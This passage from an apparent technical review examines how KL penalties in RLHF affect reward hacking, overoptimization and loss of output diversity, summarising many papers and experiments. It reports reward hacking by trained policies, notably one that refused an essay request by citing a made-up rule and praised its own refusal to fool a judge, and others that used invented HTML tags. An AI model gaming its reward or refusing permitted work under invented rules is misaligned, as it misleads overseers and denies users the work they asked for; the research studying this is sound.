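The two penalties differ in strength at the same β, so comparing columns would be unfair. But the KL penalty never gets above 0.48 at any β, while the mixed penalty reaches at least 0.70. The mixed penalty can raise B and C substantially before D dominates. It also fails if it is weak enough. At β = 0.05, D has 38% of the probability and the policy is worse than the reference.

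Their main theorem shows that, with a suitable β, the true reward of a policy learned from n recorded comparisons falls short of any chosen competitor's by an amount that shrinks as √(C/n), where C is 1 + χ² for that competitor. This guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the competitor, whereas comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

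To show the difference, they construct a problem with a safe answer worth 0.5, which the reference gives half the time, and two rare answers worth 1 and 0, which it gives with probability 1/(2n) each. With probability about 13%, the n recorded comparisons contain neither rare answer, and the learner may then mistake one for the other. If it does, with n = 100 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the mistaken reward gives the worthless answer 60% of the time under the KL penalty and 3% of the time under the mixed penalty. A larger β would protect the KL policy from this error, but the policy would then make too little use of what the data show about the safe answer.

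The resulting algorithm, χPO, replaces the log-ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its log. Huang and colleagues tested it on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o as the judge. After one pass through the data at β = 0.05, a standard setting for DPO, the win rates were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, a difference within the noise. After four passes, they were 48% for χPO and 38% for DPO. After four passes at β = 0.005, they were 52% for χPO and 0.5% for DPO. Part of that last gap arises because the same β is a stronger penalty in χPO, and the two methods had nearly equal win rates at their best settings. The experiment shows that χPO performs much better than DPO at bad settings, but not that it beats well-tuned DPO.

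The theorem also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee when preferences may be circular.

### Where the policy ends up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy does. By these definitions, the proxy in the four-response example is reasonable, with a correlation of 0.72, but the KL-penalized optimum counts as reward hacking when β is below about 0.78.

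With κ for the correlation and σ for standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

(E[v] − E_ref[v]) / σ_v ≥ (1/κ) × [ (E[r] − E_ref[r]) / σ_r − √((1 − κ²) χ²) ].

In the example, this bound guarantees a true reward of at least 0.41 at β = 4, 0.456 at β = 1, and −1.16 at β = 0.25. At β = 1 the actual value is 0.462, so this bound is much tighter than the KL bound, which guarantees only 0.19. But using it requires knowing the correlation. A developer who checked 100 samples from the reference would miss D 37% of the time, and the proxy would then appear perfect.

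Their other change concerns tasks with many steps. The chi-squared divergence in the theorem compares occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only the action probabilities in each situation and averages the differences over steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions but pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

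The researchers tested both changes in five settings, using an additional network to estimate occupancy. In the diabetes simulation, the reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty lowered it to −599. The usual KL penalty gave −73.4, KL on occupancy −48.9, and chi-squared on occupancy −47.6. Nearly all of the gain came from comparing occupancy rather than from changing the divergence. For these results, the researchers chose the best coefficient for each method by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally cannot do.

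For single-turn text the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, because the only situation is the prompt. In the RLHF test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, while training scored 16.81 with a KL penalty, 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 9.16 with no penalty. Having a penalty mattered much more here than which divergence it used. Occupancy should matter more for agents that use tools, since small changes in their actions can lead them into situations the reference almost never reached.

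Both papers support penalizing distance from the reference, but they suggest that the penalty per nat should increase with distance. Neither result depends on the policy being a posterior.

### A reference that imitates someone trustworthy

All these guarantees depend on distance from the reference, so they are only as good as the reference. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying near a pretrained language model does not necessarily mean staying near what people would do, even though the model imitates people.

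A policy can have a small KL from a model that imitates a trusted person well and still have a large KL from the person. Suppose the person never takes some harmful action, but the model gives that action a probability of 1% because the data cannot rule it out. The model is still a good imitation, with a forward KL of 0.01 nats from the person. A policy identical to the model has a KL of zero from the model but an infinite KL from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never would.

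Reinforcement learning can then amplify these leftover probabilities. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every program that could explain the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Each program that predicts the trusted person's behaviour has a slightly longer variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-maximizing actions. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so the imitator gives the variant some weight. A policy can therefore switch to near-maximal reward after the event at a KL that depends only on the length of the extra instructions. More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

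Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. The policy played a teacher and was rewarded when the student's replies had positive sentiment, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation. It learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and once the conversation was silent, staying silent added hardly any KL. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make the policy always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave this way. With GPT-3.5-turbo as judge, the original model was preferred to the 10-nat policy 85% of the time.

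In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the KL per token was lower. Total KL is therefore more informative than KL per token for this kind of failure. The experiment confirms that a policy can steer a predictor into a simple pattern with little KL divergence, but it does not confirm the theory's claim that high-reward behaviour is simple because it is optimal.

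One proposed remedy is to change the reference policy to a pessimistic imitator of a trusted person. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible explanation of the person's behavior, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for language, and it may often have to ask for help.

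This result is a problem for the Bayesian reading. A good prior for prediction keeps some probability on everything the data have not ruled out, and a reward-seeking policy can exploit that probability. If the penalty is meant to protect people from reward errors, the reference should instead give very low probability to any action a trusted person might never take.

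## Reward hacking in experiments that vary the penalty

The bounds on reward error depend on quantities that nobody can measure for a real reward model, because the true reward is people's judgement and collecting enough of it is expensive. Experimenters therefore replace people with a model, treat its scores as the true reward, called the gold reward, and train a weaker proxy model to predict them. After optimising a policy against the proxy, they can measure how both rewards changed.

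### Gold rewards and the first sweep of β

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO.

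In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, and the initial gold reward set to zero, these curves fitted well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but neither is the penalty coefficient. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL. Under the second, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6 nats), then confirmed it at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

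Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they varied the penalty, a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL. This is expected in theory, since the tilted distribution has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL. But the gold reward at a given KL stayed the same, so all the extra proxy reward was error. A penalised run levelled off sooner, at about the gold reward an unpenalised run had at the same KL. They therefore compare the penalty to early stopping, though they warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

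PPO's limit on each update also slows how fast KL from the initial model grows. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

If the penalty works like early stopping, β sets the stopping point. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. If the slope is c, one more nat of divergence adds c/(2d) of proxy reward, so a tilted policy stops at the peak of gold reward when β = c/(2d*), where d* is the value of d at that peak. A better proxy has a later peak and needs a smaller β. But finding d* requires gold rewards, which a developer doesn't have, so β is no easier to choose than a stopping time.

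Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the decline to the reward model's training data, which come from the initial policy. The reward model that best fits those data is usually not the one that would best fit the trained policy's responses, and more data from the initial policy would not fix this. They therefore refit the reward model during training, weighting each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the initial policy to produce both responses. If one response has become three times as likely and the other twice as likely, the comparison gets six times the weight.

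The correction requires no new labels, and it beat standard PPO on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But its guaranteed accuracy worsens in proportion to the largest weight, so it is least reliable when the policy has moved far. A developer who uses it might lower β but would still have a reason to limit how far the policy moves.

### The same hump without a reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). The SLiC loss is zero once the preferred answer is ahead by a fixed margin. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

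As β fell and KL rose, win rates increased and then declined. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, did about as well. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

Win rates in runs with a small β often peaked after only a quarter of the data, then fell as KL kept growing. Stopping early would have helped these runs, as it did in the reinforcement learning experiments.

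However, a larger β did not reduce every kind of exploitation. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length better predicted the log-ratio between policy and reference in small models and under tight KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little room to change, as under a strong penalty, relies more on simple features such as length.

### A sweep that did not stop the hacking

Language models now often replace reward models as judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller judges reasoned about the response before scoring it, and others did not. All the policies trained against the non-reasoning judges ended up reward hacking severely, though larger judges delayed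 it.

To test whether a KL penalty would reduce reward hacking, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 against their largest such judge, which had 14 billion parameters. They set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar hacking at every setting.

One explanation comes from the tilted distribution. With GRPO's rescaled rewards, when one output scores two standard deviations above another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of exp(2/β), or about 500 million at β = 0.1. That penalty would exclude a trick only if the trick were extraordinarily rare under the reference. A much larger β might have prevented the hacking, but it would have left less room for improvement. The sweep covers only one judge and one policy, so a KL penalty might still prevent hacking with others.

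Policies trained against the reasoning judges seemed much better because their gold scores kept rising. But Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the Llama policy had learned to deceive the gold judge as well. Asked for an essay about habits, it refused, cited a made-up rule against writing essays, marked the end of its response and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave this response 9 out of 9. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark.

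Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty in these runs because they had not seen it improve performance. But a penalty that prevented this trick would have lowered the gold score, so it would have appeared to make performance worse. In any experiment with a gold model, if that model wrongly rewards the same behavior as the proxy, the results understate both the hacking and any reduction in hacking from the penalty.

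### Where the penalty helped

In other experiments the penalty improved true performance, sometimes by a lot. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared training with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with their own alternative, gradient regularization. They used Qwen2.5 models on two tasks. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, they trained a reward model on choices made by GPT-4.1 Nano, then used GPT-4.1 Nano to judge the final policies. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward came either from a rule that checked the answer or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model given the correct answer. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting.

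| Task and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
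| GSM8K, rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers, and the GSM8K figures are true accuracy. The KL penalty helped in all five comparisons where a learned model supplied the reward. Without it, the larger policy trained against a judge lost nearly all its ability to solve GSM8K problems, but with a β of 0.05 its accuracy rose to 55.5%. In the smaller policy's runs, the researchers saw excessive brackets and invented HTML tags that led the judge to give undeserved rewards.

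With the rule as the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger one. A rule that checks a number is much harder to exploit, so the penalty had less reward hacking to prevent. But the researchers did not tune β for GSM8K, and a smaller value might have lowered accuracy less.

The AlpacaFarm results suggest that the penalty is more than a form of early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early according to its win rate during training, including the runs without a penalty, and the penalty still raised the win rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points. However, they tried several values of β and kept the best, which favours the penalty somewhat. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the win rate also varied widely when they repeated the whole process from supervised fine-tuning onward, with the three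 KL-penalised runs scoring 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%.

Using a penalty also did better than using none in the RLHF experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues, and in InstructGPT's human ratings, which don't depend on a gold model.

It is less clear how such a small β could prevent reward hacking in the GSM8K policies. The judge's part of the reward ran from 0 to 2, so if a trick earned one extra point, the exact optimum would multiply its odds by exp(1/0.05), again about 500 million. An ideally trained policy would therefore have adopted the trick unless the reference used it less than about once in 500 million responses. The penalty probably helped by slowing or redirecting training so that the policy did not reach the trick before the run ended. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with GRPO, which rescales rewards, while Ackermann and colleagues used a variant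 that does not. This difference may partly explain why a similar β failed in one case and worked in the other.

### Why resetting the reference beats a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference with the current policy, as DeepSeek-R1's training did. Training for k rounds at β has the same optimum as training for one round at β/k, so if only the optimum mattered, resets would just be an indirect way to weaken the penalty.

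The experiment used Reddit summaries and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, with the reference policy reset every 200 steps. The table gives win rates against the summaries in the dataset.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

With Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets at any KL from the initial model. In one comparison, the researchers set β to 0.3 with resets and 0.06 without, so that the theoretical optima would coincide after five rounds. By then the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. A third version, which kept the original reference and lowered β to β/i in round i, did better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

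In their explanation, the proxy reward rises quickly at the start of each round and the gradient is large. Once the reward levels off, further training shrinks the gradient, and the policy settles where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. Meanwhile, the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current responses. Resetting the reference to this policy then starts the next round where the reward is fairly reliable, and the penalty keeps the policy nearby. A weaker fixed penalty lets the policy keep moving without settling, while a declining one allows it to settle but keeps pulling it toward the original model.

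Flatness in the proxy reward should matter because a good answer usually stays good after a small change in wording. If true quality changes slowly between similar responses but the proxy reward jumps, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy at a sharp peak of proxy reward is therefore likely to be exploiting an error. The formal proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which text does not have. Flatness also gives no protection against a broad region where the proxy is consistently wrong.

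Gradient regularization favors flat regions directly by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. The code computes the gradient, takes a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to correct the update. This method has no reference model, yet it did better than the KL penalty in every row of the first table. Its runs also used a higher learning rate, which the researchers had found worked well for it.

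If the code used GRPO's usual k3 as the KL estimate in its loss, training followed the forward KL, and resets are then not equivalent to a weaker β. In the four-response example, the forward-KL optimum gives D 87% of the time after two rounds at β = 1, but 80% after one round at β = 0.5. This difference would tend to make resets exploit the proxy more, so it is unlikely to explain their higher gold reward. Resets are also not reliably better. On AlpacaFarm, an ordinary KL penalty beat them at two of the three model sizes, including the largest, where it scored 52.8% to their 49.2%.

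### Exploits that many prompts share

At the exact optimum, exploits make up the same share of passing answers as they do under the reference. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) checked whether training ends there. Their policy is a transformer with 101,706 parameters that multiplies single-digit numbers. There are only 64 problems and 100 possible two-digit answers, so the researchers could compute the probability of every answer to every problem throughout training.

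The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. At one extreme, each problem had its own wrong answer, and at the other, all 64 problems shared the same one. The checker had the same number of errors in both cases. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of passing answers were exploits.

Without a KL penalty, the outcome depended on the type of exploit and the learning rate. The table shows the average change in the exploits' share of passing answers.

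| Learning rate | Isolated exploits | One exploit shared by all problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The reason is that all the problems share the same weights. When the checker accepts an answer to one problem, the update makes that answer more likely on other problems too, and when the checker rejects it, the update makes it less likely. Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer with the same probability p on every problem, a fraction u of problems accept it, and the policy's overall pass rate is V. GRPO-style updates compare each reward with the average, so accepting problems push the answer up by p(1 − V) and rejecting ones push it down by pV. The average push is

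u p(1 − V) − (1 − u) pV = p(u − V).

At the initial pass rate of about 0.475, the formula gives a positive value for a shared exploit, which works on every problem, and a negative value for an isolated one, which works on a single problem. The formula captures only one of several effects of shared weights, and the others are about as large. But when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the difference between shared and isolated exploits disappeared.

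With isolated exploits, raising the coefficient β of an exact KL penalty to 0.3 restored the original share of exploits, as the theory predicts, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. With that share of exploits, even a policy that always passed could have reached an accuracy of at most about 0.87, so most of the loss came from exploits that training without the penalty would have removed. The rest came from the policy passing less often. If training amplifies an exploit, the penalty should help by pulling the exploit's share back toward its original level. Whether the penalty helps therefore depends on whether the reference policy's mixture of honest answers and exploits is better than the mixture training would produce without it.

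Fixing the checker can matter more than changing the penalty. Li and colleagues compared removing the one shared exploit with removing the isolated exploits on all 64 problems. Both fixes correct the same number of errors, but removing the shared exploit led to accuracy 8 percentage points higher at a learning rate of 0.001 and 38 points higher at 0.003. The experiment is tiny, and the researchers planted the exploits themselves, so these figures may not carry over to large models.

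### Endpoint or path

These experiments most weaken the claim that a policy is good because it approximates the right posterior. Resets and a weaker penalty have the same ideal posterior but produced very different gold rewards. Li and colleagues' policy reached the posterior's mixture of answers at β = 0.3, which made it less accurate. A defender of the Bayesian reading can correctly reply that the reward and the prior were wrong in these cases. But developers apply the penalty because the reward is unreliable, and here the target distribution poorly predicted which method would work best with such a reward.

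These results give little support to the view that a KL penalty helps by promoting exploration. In a sweep with Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a larger penalty coefficient β kept the policy at low KL but reduced exploration. The runs in which a penalty raised true performance are better explained by protection from a bad reward than by a wider search for good answers.

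KL works better as a stand-in for harm, since changing β in Gao and colleagues' runs did not change the gold reward at a given KL. But this relationship holds only within one training method. Best-of-n sampling and PPO have different curves of gold reward against KL, and resetting the reference gave a higher gold reward than keeping it fixed at the same KL. *Mitigating Reward Hacking* argues that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. Its method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward than any β in the sweep, at a moderate KL.

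In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the direction of weight updates, which a KL penalty cannot distinguish. They found that the few directions accounting for most of each update changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Confining updates to directions taken from a clean reference delayed hacking on mathematics problems and better preserved performance.

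## Loss of diversity under the penalty

A policy can lose variety without exploiting any reward error if it gives one good answer almost every time when many others are just as good. This can happen even under a KL penalty, although for any β above zero the tilted distribution gives some probability to every response the reference can produce. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists four papers from 2021 to 2023 in which reinforcement learning made samples less diverse. Later work usually cites a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues for this trade-off between diversity and quality. In an example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked to pick a random digit answered 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs.

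Stages of post-training other than reinforcement learning can also reduce diversity. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites a finding by Jang and colleagues that collapse on such prompts grows at every stage of post-training, including some that usually have neither a reward nor a penalty. Penalised training can also lose diversity through five mechanisms of its own. Three make the optimum itself narrow, and two prevent training from reaching a varied optimum.

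### An optimum that is already narrow

Full support does little to guarantee diversity, because a positive probability can be extremely small. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the better one is exp(100) times as likely at the optimum, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. At β = 0.1 the factor is only 2.7. A learned reward almost never gives two good poems the same score, so with a small β the optimal policy nearly always produces the higher-scoring one rather than the other.

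Responses with exactly equal rewards keep the same relative proportions they had under the reference policy, so lowering β never makes a rare correct proof more likely relative to a common one. A developer therefore cannot get an even spread of good answers by adjusting β alone. A large β reduces the effect of reward gaps but also keeps more of the bad answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), leaves rewards below a chosen threshold alone. Among the sampled responses that reach the threshold, it takes the one most likely under the reference as an anchor, z, and gives each of the others the reward

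r̄(y) = r(z) + β [ log ρ(z) − log ρ(y) ].

Putting this into the tilted distribution gives ρ(y) exp(r̄(y)/β) = ρ(z) exp(r(z)/β). The right-hand side does not depend on y, so every good response is equally likely. In the four-response example, with a threshold of 1 and β = 1, B, C and D each have a probability of 27% and A has 20%.

For responses above the threshold, this cancels the reference term and leaves a plain entropy bonus, which helps rare exploits as much as rare good answers. If D is a bad answer that the reward model overrates, MARA raises its probability from 11% to 27%.

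In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for answering either 1 or 2 in the right format. With an ordinary reverse-KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. Many of the MARA runs learned the format and still gave the two numbers about equally often. A forward-KL penalty alone did not preserve diversity, but adding MARA to it improved diversity.

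They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward and scored its answers to creative questions with a second reward model. They added MARA to RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

| | Second model's reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
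| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version clearly beats RLOO on that measure. Neither version recovered the semantic diversity that training had removed. The gains in drug discovery were small. On one task, the number of unique high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834, but the molecules were no more varied in structure.

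### When the reward shares the reference's taste

Two answers of equal quality do not always get equal rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare responses tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, a habit they call typicality bias. They use the log-probability under a pretrained model as a measure of familiarity. If v(y) is the true quality and α the strength of the bias, the reward is

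r(y) = v(y) + α log ρ(y),

apart from a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. In the tilted distribution, exp((α/β) log ρ(y)) equals ρ(y) to the power α/β, and so

τ(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(v(y)/β).

The reference policy now affects the result through both the penalty and the reward, so equally good responses no longer keep their reference proportions. If α equals β, the 10-to-3 odds of B against C become 100 to 9, and a smaller β skews them further toward B.

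Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still found the more typical one more helpful. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another.

These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they cannot be used directly in the formula. For responses of L tokens, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βL). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token answer, which turns odds of 10 to 3 into about 3,200 to 1. For a 100-token answer it is only 1.06, although long responses already differ more in log-probability. If the estimates also hold for the rewards used in training, we would expect the greatest loss of diversity on short answers such as names and numbers.

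The KL penalty does not protect against typicality bias, because it limits overrated responses that are rare under the reference policy, and typicality bias overrates common ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* describes a similar case: if confident answers tend to be correct in the base model's output, the reward model will learn to reward confidence, and training will reinforce it.

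Prompting can recover at least some of the lost diversity. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the trained model for several responses with their probabilities, for example five jokes instead of one. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Training evidently changed the model's answer to a plain request much more than it erased the alternatives.

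### Preference collapse

The policy can fail to reproduce the spread of people's preferences even when the reward model captures them perfectly. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is then log(7/3), or about 0.85. If the reference recommends each equally often and β = 1, the policy recommends apples 70% of the time. If the reference already favours apples nine to one, the policy recommends them 95% of the time. With a balanced reference and β = 0.1, it recommends them 99.98% of the time.

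*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the distortion that comes from the reference. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the policy practically never gives one of two responses because the reference practically never does, whatever people prefer. They show that replacing KL with another f-divergence, such as chi-squared, does not remove the problem.

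In experiments with Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference policy. One response usually received nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length cause the imbalance, because each additional token lowers a response's probability. If so, much of the imbalance reflects wording rather than opinion. A model that rarely produces one particular sentence in favour of oranges may still recommend oranges often with different wording.

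One remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus whose coefficient is 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), which matches the reward model's preferences exactly. The KL penalty still applies to responses whose reference probability is below a threshold, to keep out gibberish. At β = 1 (in these experiments β divides the reward), the divergence between the policy's pairwise preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 nats. At β = 0.1 it fell from 1.53 to 1.33, but the entropy of the text, a measure of its variety, did not rise, and the average response grew from 131 tokens to 256.

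Under the Bayesian interpretation, the pull toward the reference is not a bias, because a posterior should depend on its prior. But the reference's typical length and phrasing contain very little information about what people want. Matching the split in raters' preferences is also not always the right aim. If 30% of raters prefer a wrong answer, few developers would want the model to give that answer 30% of the time.

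### Networks that cannot represent the target

With a pass/fail reward and a small β, the tilted distribution is close to the filtered model, which keeps every correct answer in its reference proportion. Dymetman argues that real networks often cannot represent this target and that a small β then favours a poor substitute. The difference in the objective between two policies is

J(π₁) − J(π₂) = (difference in pass rate) − β × (difference in KL from the reference).

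When β is small enough, any advantage in pass rate outweighs closeness to the reference. Suppose one policy gives a single memorised answer, passes 99% of the time and has a KL of 9 nats. Another gives varied answers, passes 95% of the time and has a KL of 2 nats. The first policy scores higher on the penalised objective once β is below 0.04/7, about 0.006.

Narrow policies tend to have this advantage because they are easy to represent. A network can memorise one correct answer by learning the next token at each position, but to reproduce the filtered model it must estimate, at every token, how likely each continuation is to lead to a passing answer.

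Dymetman's toy example has sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 sequences, and the reference passes about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, in which the third token depends only on the second. It has no way to remember the first token, so it cannot represent the filtered model. Gradient ascent on the exact objective gave these policies:

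| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0 nats. The bigram limit explains only part of the collapse. A bigram policy can choose any first token and copy it twice, which always passes and can produce three different sequences. If it keeps those three in their reference proportions, its KL is lower than that of a policy that always outputs 000, so it scores higher at every β above zero. The bigram limit therefore accounts for the loss of six correct sequences, but the further drop from three sequences to one must come from the training process.

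Dymetman also found that gradient ascent from the reference collapsed at small β, even with a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially.

### Forward KL as a penalty and as a target

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the textbook contrast between "mode seeking" reverse KL and "mass covering" forward KL depends on a limited family of distributions, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A family flexible enough to match the target will match it in either direction, so forward KL is not the obvious cure for lost diversity that the contrast suggests.

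They also distinguish two uses of forward KL. The first adds a penalty of β KL(ρ ‖ π), which GRPO's usual estimator approximates. This changes the optimum, but training does not minimise forward KL from any fixed target, so it has no built-in tendency to cover all good answers. The second minimises KL(p* ‖ π), where p* is the filtered model, and this penalises the policy for dropping any correct answer. Fine-tuning on the reference's own correct samples is a simple way to do this.

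A limited network that covers every answer can have a low pass rate. In Dymetman's toy example, the bigram policy with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model stays varied but passes only 39% of the time, barely more often than the untrained reference. The bigram policy with the smallest total variation distance from the filtered model (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is a compromise. Its distance is 0.37, compared with 0.67 for the collapsed policy, and a distance of 0.37 implies a pass rate of at least 63%.

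Results with language models are more encouraging. Dymetman summarises work with Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) on α-divergences, a family that runs from forward to reverse KL. Moving toward forward KL increased diversity, while moving toward reverse KL increased precision. According to the same summary, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative, improved accuracy both on a single attempt and over many attempts.

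### Training that amplifies the leader

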